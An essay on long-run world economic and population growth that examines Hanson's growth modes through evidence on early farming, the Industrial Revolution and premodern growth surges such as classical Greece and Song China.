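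The population in 5000 BC is again the test of this idea. Four million people growing at 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC would have become 30 million by then, six times the figure in Kremer's table. Zahid and colleagues point to worldwide population estimates in which growth also averages about 0.04% over most of the period since the Ice Age. Growth in Kremer's estimates averages 0.037% between 10,000 BC and AD 1, but it is 0.0045% in the first half of that period and 0.07% in the second, so the similar average does not show that growth was constant. Still, 30 million is not an absurd figure. Spread over the 130 million square kilometres of land in Kremer's regional figures, it is 0.23 people per square kilometre, slightly below the density that Weiss took from recent hunter-gatherers.

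The American foragers were also unusual because their ancestors had reached the continent only shortly before the study period, so some of their growth may have come from filling new land. Their numbers levelled off and then declined between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago, although a continent-wide study found no such decline.

A more general objection is that radiocarbon totals can hide short-term swings in population. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, point out that recent foragers have often grown by 1 to 3% a year, which, if sustained, would turn a hundred people into billions in less than two thousand years. Tax records of the Sámi, who lived by hunting and gathering in northern Scandinavia, show spurts at those rates followed by crashes in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Tallavaara and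 Jørgensen simulated a population with similar swings, drew 5,000 dates from it and added them up in the usual way. The total showed only the slow change in average population.

They interpret long-run population growth among foragers, as inferred from radiocarbon dates, as tracking how much wild food the environment provides. Foragers can keep growing in number only if nature becomes more productive, as it did when the Ice Age ended, whereas farmers can raise productivity themselves. Foraging and farming populations could therefore grow at the same rate for several thousand years for different reasons, but only the farmers could continue. By 1500, according to Kremer's figures, the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre and Australia, where nobody farmed, had 0.026. Kremer warns that the Australian estimate is at the low end, but even if Australia had five times as many people, the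 Old World would have been about 37 times as densely populated.

Newer work has mostly turned from worldwide averages to the history of individual regions, and finds surges followed by declines:

- In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) uses 5,263 dates and finds growth from about 6150 BC, a peak around 5550 BC and a decline lasting until about 4500 BC.
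- On Kyushu in Japan, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021) finds a considerable change in the growth rate about a century after the first rice farming. The window is too short for a fair comparison with other regions.
- In northern China, *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (2024) reports a roughly exponential rise in the number of sites, with an upturn between 5000 and 4000 BC. Dates from part of the Central Plains suggest rapid growth from 3500 to 3000 BC and a decline from about 2800 to 2300 BC.

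The upturn in northern China came close to the date when world growth accelerates in Kremer's table. It came long after people there began growing millet, so the start of more intensive farming may matter more than the first crops. But this explanation risks being circular if archaeologists identify intensive farming partly by the crowded settlements it is supposed to explain.

*Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (2023) finds boom and bust in the number and size of settlements as well as in radiocarbon dates, so the dating method probably did not create the pattern. Climate may explain some of the timing. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) links population cycles lasting several centuries to changes in solar activity and in how stable the climate was. Reviewing such work, Freeman and colleagues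 conclude that births and deaths moved back towards balance within a few centuries of farming's arrival, that many regions had several waves of growth, and that foragers had such waves too. Freeman, Hard and colleagues (2021), in *Radiocarbon data may support a Malthus-Boserup model of hunter-gatherer population expansion*, had already proposed that foragers under pressure adopt new ways of getting food, which can then support more people.

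Uneven research is a problem for all of these studies. The worldwide database used in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024) has many dates for southern Asia between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and none before or after. This is probably because archaeologists chose to date sites from that period, rather than because the region was empty the rest of the time.

The regional evidence supports a temporary increase in growth after farming arrived. The case for a lasting increase depends more on how large the population eventually became. Successive local surges could add up to steady growth in the world total, but in that case no individual farming society grew at the constant rate attributed to the farming mode.

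### Whether one factor was responsible

Fully modern people lived for tens of thousands of years without farming, then took it up independently in at least seven regions within the past 11,700 years. If each region had been equally likely to start at any time in the past 50,000 years, the chance of all seven starting so late would be about 1 in 26,000, so coincidence is a poor explanation. A single genius or invention is no better, because people in Mexico could not have learned farming from people in the Fertile Crescent. The cause must have been a change that affected the whole world.

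Climate is the obvious candidate explanation. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001), Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that Ice Age climates were too dry and unstable for farming and that the air held too little carbon dioxide for plants to grow well. The Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago, removed these obstacles. Groups that got more food from each piece of land could then outnumber and displace their neighbours, so farming was bound to spread, however slowly. The better climate would also have helped foragers, which fits the growth that Zahid and colleagues measured in Wyoming and Colorado.

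Climate alone can't explain why farming never appeared in the previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago. Either people then lacked some necessary ability or knowledge, or there were too few of them. Climate also doesn't explain why farming began more than six thousand years later in eastern North America than in the Fertile Crescent. Regions differed in their wild plants and animals and in how crowded they were. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* (2016) attributes farming there mainly to crowding, based on radiocarbon dates from the area around the seven sites with the earliest domesticated plants. If so, population growth helped bring about farming there, and farming then increased the population further.

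In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011), the economist Samuel Bowles estimated that the first farmers produced no more calories per hour of work than foragers did, which is evidence against the idea that people took up farming because it was an easier way to get food. He used records of foragers and of farmers with hand tools and plenty of land, and accounted for the labour of storing and processing food, the wait for a harvest and the risk that it would fail. The estimates are rough, and they measure output per hour of work, not per hectare. Farming could still have supported more people on the same land, even if each meal took just as much work.

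Bowles suggested that farming spread because farming groups had more children and could defeat their neighbours in war. He and Jung-Kyoo Choi later argued that farming also needed private property, because nobody will tend a field for months if others may take the crop. They argued that property was impractical before farming, since wild animals and scattered plants are hard to own, so the two had to develop together. A stable climate is the closest thing to a single cause, but it only made farming possible. World growth did not visibly increase for several thousand years afterwards, while people bred better crops, settled down, worked out who owned the harvest and spread onto new land.

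## The third increase: industry

Economic historians have estimates of output itself for the last two centuries, so the third increase is much better documented than the other two. The table gives average yearly growth rates for the world. All rows but the last come from Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), which joins modern national accounts to rougher estimates for earlier centuries. The last row uses World Bank data reproduced in Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*.

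| Period | Population | Output per person | World product | Doubling time of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 460 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.27% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 217 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.40% | 0.54% | 0.93% | 75 years |
| 1870–1913 | 0.80% | 1.30% | 2.11% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 0.93% | 0.88% | 1.82% | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | 1.93% | 2.92% | 4.90% | 14 years |
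| 1973–2001 | 1.62% | 1.41% | 3.05% | 23 years |
| 2023 | 0.88% | 1.94% | 2.83% | 25 years |

World economic growth peaked between 1950 and 1973. Population was growing faster than ever before, and Europe and Japan were rebuilding and catching up with American methods. According to Broadberry and Fukao in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*, French output per person grew about 4% a year in that period, compared with 1.5% between 1870 and 1913. Growth has been slower since. Even the International Monetary Fund's recent figures, which give poorer countries more weight than the World Bank series does, are only a little above 3%.

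Hanson's 15-year doubling time for industry is closer to the pace of the post-war boom than to today's. Maddison's figures average 3.9% growth a year between 1950 and 2001, a doubling every 18 years. Hanson's doubling time is shorter because it is based on DeLong's preferred series, which includes an allowance for new goods, such as electric light and antibiotics, whose benefits ordinary price indexes miss. That allowance makes the total gain in income per person since 1800 about four times as large, which adds roughly 0.7 percentage points a year. Without it, the growth rate implied by Hanson's doubling time falls from 4.6% a year to 3.9%. At its pace since 1973, the industrial economy grows about 40 times as fast as Hanson's farming economy, rather than the 60 times implied by his doubling time.

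Growth was already well above the farming average before there were any factories. Maddison's 0.32% a year for 1500 to 1820 is four times the 0.076% in Hanson's fit, and the levels in DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth* imply 0.37% a year between 1500 and 1800. Most of this was population growth, which American crops such as maize and potatoes helped to sustain. Income per person rose by only about 50% between 1000 and 1820, or 0.05% a year, according to the OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy*. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014) calculate in *GDP per capita since 1820* that it then rose tenfold by 2010, or 1.2% a year.

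The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023) continues Maddison's work for 169 countries up to 2022. When announcing it, the Centre concluded that the world economy accelerated only after 1820, despite earlier pockets of growth. That is right for income per person, but the date is less clear for world product, and the data around 1820 are weak. Bolt and van Zanden, who work on the database, grade historical estimates from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (guesses from proxy information). For 1820, they give a 3 to estimates for Western Europe, East Asia and the countries Europeans settled, such as the United States, and a 4 to estimates for everywhere else.

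### Britain's slow takeoff

Britain industrialised first and has some of the best early records, so it is the natural place to look for a sudden increase in growth. In 1960 the economic historian Walt Rostow dated Britain's "take-off" to the two decades from 1783 to 1802. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates in 1962 that seemed to fit his dates. They estimated that output grew about 0.7% a year between 1760 and 1780, 2.1% between 1780 and 1801, and 3.1% between 1801 and 1831.

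In the 1980s Nick Crafts and Knick Harley revised these estimates. In 1985 Crafts lowered the last two rates to about 1.3% and 2.0%, and the estimate of growth per person in the early nineteenth century from 1.6% a year to 0.5%. Part of the disagreement was over how much weight to give cotton, which grew very fast from almost nothing. Suppose one industry grows 8% a year and the rest of the economy 1%. Total growth is 2.4% if that industry makes up a fifth of output, but only 1.7% if it makes up a tenth.

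The revision meant that British income grew more slowly towards its known nineteenth-century level, so it must have started from a higher one. As *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) points out, this implied substantial growth before the middle of the eighteenth century. *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) measured that earlier growth by adding up the output of farms, workshops and services year by year. It found that income per person grew 0.20% a year in England between 1270 and 1700, and 0.48% a year in Britain between 1700 and 1870, which is close to the Crafts and Harley estimates. On these numbers, the Industrial Revolution raised the growth of income per person by a factor of about two and a half.

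The early growth came in episodes, and one of the strongest was during the Black Death. When plague kills much of the population, the survivors have more land each, so their incomes rise even if production methods haven't improved. Finding when lasting improvement began requires separating that effect from growth in productivity, meaning the output people get from given amounts of land, labour and capital.

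### Productivity in England from 1250

Bouscasse and colleagues do this with wages and population, two of the best-recorded series over such a long period. In their simplest model the logarithm of the real wage is

w = φ + a − αl,

where l is the logarithm of the number of workers, a is the logarithm of productivity, φ is a constant, and α measures how strongly extra workers on the same land push wages down. Between 1300 and 1450 plague halved the population and wages rose. By 1630 both were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people would have earned more. After that, wages and population began to rise together, which only higher productivity can explain in this model.

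The change in wages and population between 1340 and 1360, before and after the Black Death, gives an α of 0.70, so a one-third fall in the number of workers raises wages by about a third. Any wage change that population can't explain is then a change in productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues next add capital, and finally let the importance of land change after 1760. The growth rates below are per decade.

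| Model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Land, labour and capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| The same, with land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The last row is the preferred result in *When Did Growth Begin?*, and the published version reports the same rates. An earlier version gave slightly different rates, 3% and 6% per decade, and put the second break around 1770, but it also reported zero growth before 1600. In the preferred model, productivity growth rises only modestly at the Industrial Revolution, from 0.2% to 0.5% a year.

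The large difference between the second and third rows comes from land. Before steam power, energy came mostly from firewood and from food for people and animals, all of which took up land, while coal did not. Estimates by E. A. Wrigley, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, show energy use in England and Wales rising from 169 petajoules in 1700 to 1,835 in 1850, almost entirely because of coal. By the model's estimate, a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% in 1760 and by 0.29% in 1860.

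In a Malthusian economy with steady productivity growth, population and output eventually grow at the rate of productivity growth divided by that land figure. With productivity growth of 2% a decade and a land figure of 0.54, output grows 3.7% a decade and doubles about every 190 years. With 5% and 0.29, it grows 17% a decade and doubles in about 40 years. The faster growth reflects both a modest improvement in productivity and a looser land constraint, whose effects multiply. If land had stayed as important as before, 5% productivity growth would have given only 9%.

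One reason to be careful with this account is that the model holds the importance of land constant until 1760, since there are no good data on capital before then. But coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, mostly for heating, so land may have started to matter less long before steam engines were common. In that case, some of the productivity growth after 1600 was an earlier stage of the same escape from land. The model also infers land's declining importance after 1760 from rents that rose only modestly while labour and capital grew explosively, but imported cotton, sugar and grain would also have held rents down.

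The start date is also less certain than the abstract suggests. In the simple model, there is a 60% chance that productivity growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680. The fuller models give stronger support for 1600. The historian Gregory Clark, using wages, rents and returns on capital, had found English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500, and trace part of the disagreement to an error in Clark's 2010 series, which he later corrected. Their result is more believable, if only because Robert Allen's separate estimates show agricultural productivity rising by 162% over the same 350 years.

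### How a slow change can count as sudden

People in Britain would not have experienced this as a jump. At 0.48% a year, income per person rises by about a third in sixty years, and labourers often gained less. Wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, despite rising productivity, because the population was growing too. England had six million people in 1740 and almost twenty million in 1860. For the first century or so of industry, most of the extra output went into supporting more people, much as it had under farming.

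World growth rose even more slowly. Britain produced about 5% of world output in 1820, so British growth of 2% a year added only 0.1 percentage points to the world rate. The world rate climbed as other countries took up the same methods, beginning with Western Europe and the United States, and did not peak until the 1950s and 1960s.

Hanson's test, however, compares the length of the transition with the doubling time of the economy before it, which was 909 years for farming. The transition took 130 years if we date it from 1820 to 1950, or 450 years if we start it in 1500. Both are well under 909 years, so the transition was quick by this test, though it was slow for the people and firms living through it. At the old farming rate, world product would have grown by about 40% between 1500 and 1950. In Maddison's figures, it grew about 21-fold, or more than four doublings.

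Industry passes the test less clearly if we take the previous doubling time from the centuries just before the transition. World product was doubling every 460 years between 1000 and 1500, and a transition from 1500 to 1950 would have taken almost exactly that long. If the transition started in 1820 instead, it took 130 years, against a previous doubling time of 217. Industry still passes, but only because the test then counts the faster growth after 1500 as part of the old economy. England's record alone can't show whether the transition was sudden, because if its productivity growth before 1600 was really zero, the old economy had no doubling time and any transition would count as sudden.

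The slow Malthusian response of England's population to income also weakens the assumption, used in the older world estimates, that incomes stayed near subsistence. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that doubling income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, population took between 116 and 354 years to recover half its losses, depending on whether the model allows for changes in the number of days people worked. Incomes could therefore stay well above subsistence for centuries, as they may have done in ancient Rome or Song China.

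### Coal, colonies, knowledge and institutions

Allen argues that wages in Britain were unusually high and coal was unusually cheap, so it paid to develop machines that saved labour by burning coal or by letting one worker do the spinning of many. In a 2009 article he estimated that buying a spinning jenny, an early hand-powered machine with several spindles, earned a return of about 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France. That difference could explain why the French did not adopt the jenny, even if they were just as inventive. Allen's theory fits the evidence that growth began in the seventeenth century, because in his account earlier growth had made British wages high. But the wage evidence is disputed. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected records of hand spinners' earnings and found much lower pay than Allen had assumed, which would remove much of the incentive to replace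 them.

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, emphasizes useful knowledge. He distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. Earlier societies had many clever techniques, but an inventor who doesn't know why a technique works has to improve it by trial and error, and progress tends to stop. In eighteenth-century Europe, people who studied nature increasingly exchanged letters and books with people who made things, and Britain had many craftsmen skilled enough to turn designs into working machines. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, for example, relied on the discovery that the atmosphere has weight.

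Mokyr's theory is better than Allen's at explaining why growth continued after the first inventions, when wages and coal prices had changed. But it is harder to test, because a culture that values improvement does not have a start date. The broad timing is right, since printing spread after 1450 and literacy rose in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but many of the early textile machines owed little to science.

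In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the Yangzi delta in China was about as prosperous as England until well into the eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land. In his account, Britain escaped this shortage because it had coal near its industrial centres and colonies to supply goods that took a lot of land to produce. He estimates that replacing American cotton with wool would have taken about 23 million acres of British pasture in 1830, and that replacing coal with firewood would have taken about 15 million acres of forest in 1815.

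Maddison rejected Pomeranz's comparison and thought Europe had pulled ahead, partly because of the growth of its towns. The share of Western Europeans in towns of over 10,000 people rose from almost nothing in the year 1000 to 10.6% in 1800, while the Chinese share rose from 3% to 3.8%. Newer work partly supports both sides. Bolt and van Zanden report that two independent teams found Chinese output per person falling by about a third during the eighteenth century. That puts the divergence before industry, against Pomeranz, but it also suggests that China was considerably richer in 1700 than one would expect from its position in 1800. Pomeranz's point about land holds either way, because it matches the declining importance of land in the English estimates, though those estimates don't show how much of the decline was due to coal and how much to colonial imports.

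Other historians credit institutions. The best-known version, by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, starts from the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament lasting power over the Crown and gave investors more reason to trust that the king would not seize their property. The productivity data is evidence against this as an explanation of how growth began. In the simple model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity had already risen 34% between 1600 and 1680. It grew 4.2% a decade from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% a decade from 1680 to 1810, with no sign of a break after the revolution.

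Institutional explanations that start earlier fare better. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property and won it in the conflicts of the seventeenth century. On this view, growth came first and the political reforms helped to sustain it. Allen has proposed that small farmers had gained firm rights to their land by the sixteenth century, which gave them a reason to improve it. Both explanations are compatible with a start around 1600, but so are the Reformation and the sale of monastic land, the growth of London from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, and several other developments. Knowing when growth began helps to rule out causes that came too late, but is much less useful for choosing among the many that came early enough.

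### The Galor-Weil model

Economists have also built models in which the same economy passes from stagnation to growth without any outside push. Oded Galor and David Weil published one of the most influential in 2000. Its main variables are population, technology, education and the number of children parents choose to have.

Technology improves faster when there are more people to have ideas and when they are better educated. At first the population is small, so progress is very slow. Land is fixed, and parents spend any extra income on having more children. A parent who needs an income c to survive and would earn z by working all the time can spend a share 1 − c/z of their time on children. As z rises, parents spend more of their time on children until they reach the share they prefer, and then that share stays constant.

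During this long early period nobody educates their children, because the skills parents pass on at home are good enough in a world that hardly changes. But the population keeps growing, and progress very gradually speeds up. Eventually technology changes so fast that old skills lose value within a lifetime. Education then becomes worthwhile, because educated people adapt more easily. Their children speed up progress further, which makes education even more valuable.

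In the model, the economy can stay in a state of slow progress and no education while the population is small. Above a threshold population, that state no longer exists, and the economy has to move to one with fast progress and high education. The growth rate changes abruptly even though its underlying cause, population, has grown only gradually.

In the model, fertility rises before it falls. Each child has one parent, so one child per parent keeps the population constant. Suppose parents are willing to spend at most 20% of their time on children and an uneducated child takes 10%. A parent whose income is 10% above subsistence has 9% of their time to spare, enough for 0.9 children. At 25% above subsistence, the parent can have two. If education then doubles the time each child takes, the number drops to one. Population growth stops absorbing the gains from technology, and income per person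 can rise indefinitely.

The order of events fits this account, since population boomed in early industrial Britain and birth rates fell later. But British fertility did not fall decisively until the 1870s, about a century after the first cotton mills, and mass schooling arrived at about the same time as that fall. Education therefore looks more important for sustaining modern growth than for starting it. It is also unclear why Britain crossed the threshold rather than China, which had far more people, unless the number of people exchanging ideas matters more than total population.

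### The Hansen-Prescott model

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (2002) presents a model without education or any link between population and ideas. The model has two technologies for producing the same good: a traditional one that uses land, labour and capital, and a modern one that uses only labour and capital. Both exist from the beginning, and each improves at its own constant rate, but for a long time producers use only the traditional one because the modern one is too expensive.

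In the traditional economy, population growth keeps the wage w and the rental price of capital r roughly constant. The modern technology starts to pay once its productivity exceeds

(r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ),

where θ is capital's share of the costs. This expression does not change much while the old economy lasts, and the productivity of the modern technology keeps rising, so it must cross the line sooner or later. Hansen and Prescott set its growth at about 1.2% a year, compared with 0.09% for the traditional technology. If factory goods cost four times too much at the start, they become competitive after about 116 years.

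Labour and capital then move into the modern sector. Because that sector needs no land, adding workers no longer lowers output per worker as it did before, and growth in income per person rises towards 2% a year. Neither technology changes at the moment of transition, so someone looking only at total output might wrongly attribute the sharp increase in growth to a new invention.

The English evidence supports the idea that production shifted away from land, but gives less support to the assumption that the modern technology had been improving steadily all along. Hansen and Prescott's model shows how a hidden trend can produce a visible jump, but it takes the trend as given. It doesn't explain why a technology that nobody uses would improve at all, let alone more than ten times as fast as the one everybody uses. The date of the transition in the model depends entirely on how far behind the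 modern technology was to begin with.

### Threshold or accident

In both models, industrialisation is inevitable once population (Galor and Weil) or the productivity of an unused technology (Hansen and Prescott) has grown enough. Hanson similarly suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy makes more attempts at finding one.

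Pomeranz's account is at the other extreme, since it implies that Britain might have stayed in the same trap as the Yangzi delta if its coal had been somewhere else and it had been unable to exploit the Americas. Allen's theory also depends on local luck, but only for a time, because engines that use less coal eventually become profitable where coal is expensive. Accounts based on 1688 depend on a political struggle that could have gone the other way. Mokyr's account relies partly on accident, because he thinks Europe's division into competing states protected people with unwelcome ideas by letting them move to another country.

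Farming began independently in at least seven regions and industry in only one, but this does not show that industry was less likely to arise. Farming took thousands of years to spread, so other regions had time to invent it themselves. Industrial methods reached every continent within about 150 years, so a society that would otherwise have industrialised on its own in 1950 would already have encountered them.

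The two kinds of explanation can also both be right. A threshold could have made industrialisation likely somewhere within a few centuries, and coal, wages or politics could have been the reason it happened in Britain in the eighteenth century. An industrial revolution was impossible in 5000 BC, even where coal was plentiful. It is much harder to say whether one could have failed to happen by, say, 2500, because a single case provides very little evidence.

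### Networks of specialists

Hanson reasoned that if a growth mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector inside a slower economy, that sector should have been growing at the future rate well before it was noticeable in economic totals. To find what was new, he looked for things that were already doubling every 6 to 15 years in the eighteenth century, the range of industrial doubling times in his fits.

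According to Derek de Solla Price, a historian who counted scientific journals in the 1960s, their number had doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world product was taking around a century to double. At that rate, the number of journals grows tenfold every 50 years. Between 1650 and 1750, the numbers of journals and scientific societies had both doubled about every 30 years. Hanson infers that the new element may have been the way knowledge spread. In the farming economy, seeds and tools passed from one place to the next among people who did broadly similar work, whereas scientific specialists exchanged ideas with others in their subject wherever they lived.

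The matching growth rates are weak evidence for this idea, though it is attractive and close to Mokyr's. Price's other measures grew at different speeds, with important discoveries doubling every 20 years and American engineers every 10. Among so many measures, one was likely to match the growth of the world economy. As Hanson says, many things grow much faster than the economy while they are small, and nearly all of them slow down later. The 15-year doubling time for world product is also uncertain, because it depends on the allowance for new goods and on the post-war boom. Hanson claims only that the match "suggests, though only weakly" that scientific networks made the difference. A stronger case would have to show that the industries that grew first drew on those networks more than others did, which would be difficult for cotton spinning, the most dramatic of them.

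## Surges and inventions that did not raise the world growth rate for good

Hanson counts only increases in growth that were worldwide, sustained and sudden, so he leaves out classical Greece, Song China, the potato, railways, electricity and computers. All of them increased output, and some regional economies grew several times faster than the farming average for a century or more.

### Golden ages that faded

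Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, argued that many premodern economies had spurts, which he called efflorescences, in which population and living standards rose together. He was objecting to an older view among economic historians that growth in the centuries before industry was slow or absent, interrupted by crises. DeLong, in *Malthusian History Not Static*, quotes Goldstone's definition of an efflorescence as the opposite of a crisis: a fairly sharp, often unexpected upturn that people later remember as a golden age.

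*Dating the Great Divergence* (Goldstone, 2021) explains why these growth surges end. A society adopts several better techniques, such as the heavy ploughs and windmills of medieval Europe, and incomes rise while the techniques spread. After a few decades, everyone who can use them has them, productivity stops rising, and population growth absorbs any further gains.

Holland is the best-measured case. Its output quadrupled between 1540 and 1640 as the Dutch improved their ships, drained land and took over the Baltic trade. For more than a century after that, output never rose more than 2% above its peak in the 1640s. Income per person had stopped growing even earlier, in the 1590s. Holland never had more than 900,000 people, or about one in six hundred of the world's population, so its boom hardly affected world growth even while it lasted.

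Goldstone thinks that societies usually kept the higher income they had reached, even though it stopped growing. Broadberry (2020), replying to him in a paper also titled *Dating the Great Divergence*, points out that if so, incomes would have trended upwards through most of history. In Italy and Spain, periods of growth alternated with periods of decline and left little lasting gain. Only Britain and the Netherlands mostly kept their gains. The dispute matters for dating the rise of Europe, but on either view these surges were not sustained, because growth stopped whether incomes then levelled off or fell.

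Successive golden ages also seem to have peaked at similar incomes. In *Urbanization, Citizenship, and Economic Growth in the Long Run*, Goldstone puts output per person, in 1990 dollars, at $1,872 in northern and central Italy in 1450, $1,906 in the richest part of China in 1700 and $1,877 in the Netherlands in 1750. He puts Roman Italy and classical Greece not far below. The Chinese figure is the least secure, because it comes from multiplying the national average by a fixed factor. If the pattern is real, each surge raised a society's income towards the same limit but did not raise that limit for later surges.

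### Classical Greece

Ober (2022), in *Economic Development in Antiquity*, estimates that consumption per person in the Greek world roughly doubled between 800 and 300 BC, while the population grew at least tenfold. Together these imply a twentyfold increase in total output, or growth of 0.6% a year, which doubles output every 116 years. Hanson's estimate of the doubling time for the farming economy is 909 years.

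Ober relies on indirect evidence. Athenian labourers in the late fourth century BC earned 13 to 16 litres of wheat a day, about four times what they needed to survive, and nearly a third of Greeks lived in towns of at least 5,000 people. His 2023 Hoover Institution table shows house floor plans growing 3.5 times and household goods five to ten times.

In *Ian Morris’s calculations about the ancient Greek economy*, the blogger Pseudoerasmus (2015) finds it unbelievable that population and living standards both grew so much. The model that Bouscasse and colleagues fitted to England helps to explain why. In its simplest version, ten times as many workers on the same land would push wages down to a fifth of their old level (10 to the power of −0.7 is about 0.2). For incomes to double instead, productivity would have to rise tenfold, or 4.7% a decade for five hundred years. In the same model,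 England's productivity grew about 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810, which is less than half as long.

The Greeks worked around the limit on land by settling new coasts from Sicily to the Black Sea and importing wheat from Ukraine and Egypt. By 300 BC only about a third of them lived in what Ober calls core Greece, roughly the southern part of the modern country. Still, the figure for living standards is more doubtful than the one for population. Another post by the same blogger, *Economic Growth in Ancient Greece* (2015), points out that most of the evidence, such as larger cities, would look the same if the Greeks had become more numerous but no richer.

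Even at face value, the Greek surge was too small to change world growth much. According to an article from SIOE, a society of institutional economists, there were about 330,000 Greek speakers around 1000 BC and 8 to 10 million around 323 BC. Kremer's figures imply that world population grew from 50 million to about 127 million over the same period, so Greek speakers account for roughly a ninth of the increase. The true share is probably lower, because some of the new Greek speakers must have been locals who adopted the language. World population growth did double in the first millennium BC, but most of the growth happened elsewhere.

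The surge was not sustained either. Core Greece was already declining in the third century BC, though Greek cities in western Anatolia flourished for about another century. Ober blames the loss of self-government under Rome, whose emperors taxed the cities heavily and increasingly directed their economy. He doubts that the Greeks had run out of food, since imports made up for bad harvests. At the peak, core Greece had about 3 million people, each consuming three times subsistence. After AD 400 it seldom had more than a million, each consuming about one and a half times subsistence, so total consumption fell by about five-sixths. Core Greece did not regain its ancient population until the early twentieth century.

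### Song China

China under the Northern Song dynasty came closest to affecting the whole world. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, reconstruct Chinese output from official records of households, farmland, mines and taxes. They find that output grew 0.87% a year between 980 and 1120, doubling every 80 years and more than tripling over the period.

By 1100 about a third of the world's people probably lived in China. Growth of 0.87% a year there would have added almost 0.3 percentage points to the world growth rate, nearly four times the average world rate during the farming era. In Kremer's figures, world population growth rose from 0.09% a year between 800 and 1000 to 0.19% in the eleventh century, then slowed to 0.12% in the twelfth and stopped in the thirteenth.

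Some of the recorded growth in China may only reflect better records. The dynasty was only twenty years old in 980, and its officials may not yet have registered every household. If they missed a fifth of households at the start and none at the end, the population really grew 0.71% a year, which would still be very fast for a farming society.

Population also grew 0.87% a year, so output per person did not rise. Farmers adopted Champa rice, a high-yielding variety from Southeast Asia, and average rice yields rose by 18%, but this only helped to offset the shrinking amount of land per person. The dynasty's ironworks, which some historians have seen as an industrial revolution that almost happened, were much smaller than people once thought. Robert Hartwell estimated in the 1960s that China made 150,000 tons of iron in 1078, but he appears to have often multiplied government quotas by ten.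 A later estimate by Liu Sen is about 13,500 tons. The correction makes almost no difference to total output, because iron was a small part of the economy.

The boom ended with invasions. The Jurchen took northern China in 1127, the Mongols conquered the rest in the following century, and population fell sharply. Chinese output in 1120 was 3.4 times its 980 level. By 1840 it was 7.9 times that level, though on a larger territory, so it grew by only 0.12% a year over those 720 years. Song China's fast growth therefore does not count as sustained. It lasted 140 years, less than a sixth of the time the farming economy took to double, and nobody can say how much longer it would have lasted without the invasions.

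### Crops from the Americas

After 1492, ships carried maize, potatoes, sweet potatoes and cassava from the Americas to the rest of the world. An acre of potatoes yields roughly three times as much food energy as an acre of grain, and potatoes grow well in cool, wet places where wheat does not.

Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian's *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization* (2011) compares Old World countries that had a lot of land suited to potatoes with countries that had little, before and after 1700, when potatoes were becoming a common field crop. If the potato mattered, population should have started growing faster in the first group than in the second only after that date. On the paper's most conservative estimate, the potato accounts for about a quarter of the growth in Old World population between 1700 and 1900, and a similar share of the growth of towns.

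Much of the best potato land is in northern Europe, where industry also began, so the method's estimate of the potato's effects could include some of the effects of coal and cotton mills. Nunn and Qian adjust for several other differences between countries. They also find that French soldiers from villages with more potato land were slightly taller after the crop arrived, which is harder to explain by industry.

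By Kremer's figures, world population grew 0.49% a year over those two centuries. Without the potato's share, a quarter of the increase, it would have grown about 0.41% a year. That difference of 0.08 percentage points is small compared with growth at the time, but it is as large as the entire growth rate of Hanson's farming economy. If potatoes had reached Europe and Asia in 2000 BC, they might have doubled world growth for two centuries.

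The increase would have ended once farmers had planted potatoes wherever they grow well. The crop can also fail, as it did in Ireland in the 1840s, when about a million people died.

The effect in China is less clear. *Of Maize and Men*, a 2016 study by Shuo Chen and James Kung, attributes about a fifth of China's population growth between 1776 and 1910 to maize, and finds that maize made people no richer. But according to Broadberry and colleagues, maize covered only 3.5% of Chinese farmland in 1850 and potatoes 1.2%. So little land seems unlikely to have fed so many of the extra people, unless officials failed to record much of the maize that settlers planted on hillsides.

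The same ships brought smallpox and measles to the Americas. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million people had died there by 1600, roughly a tenth of humanity. If so, the exchange as a whole reduced world population for its first century. Kremer's series barely shows this loss, because the atlas it relies on gives the Americas only about 14 million people in 1500.

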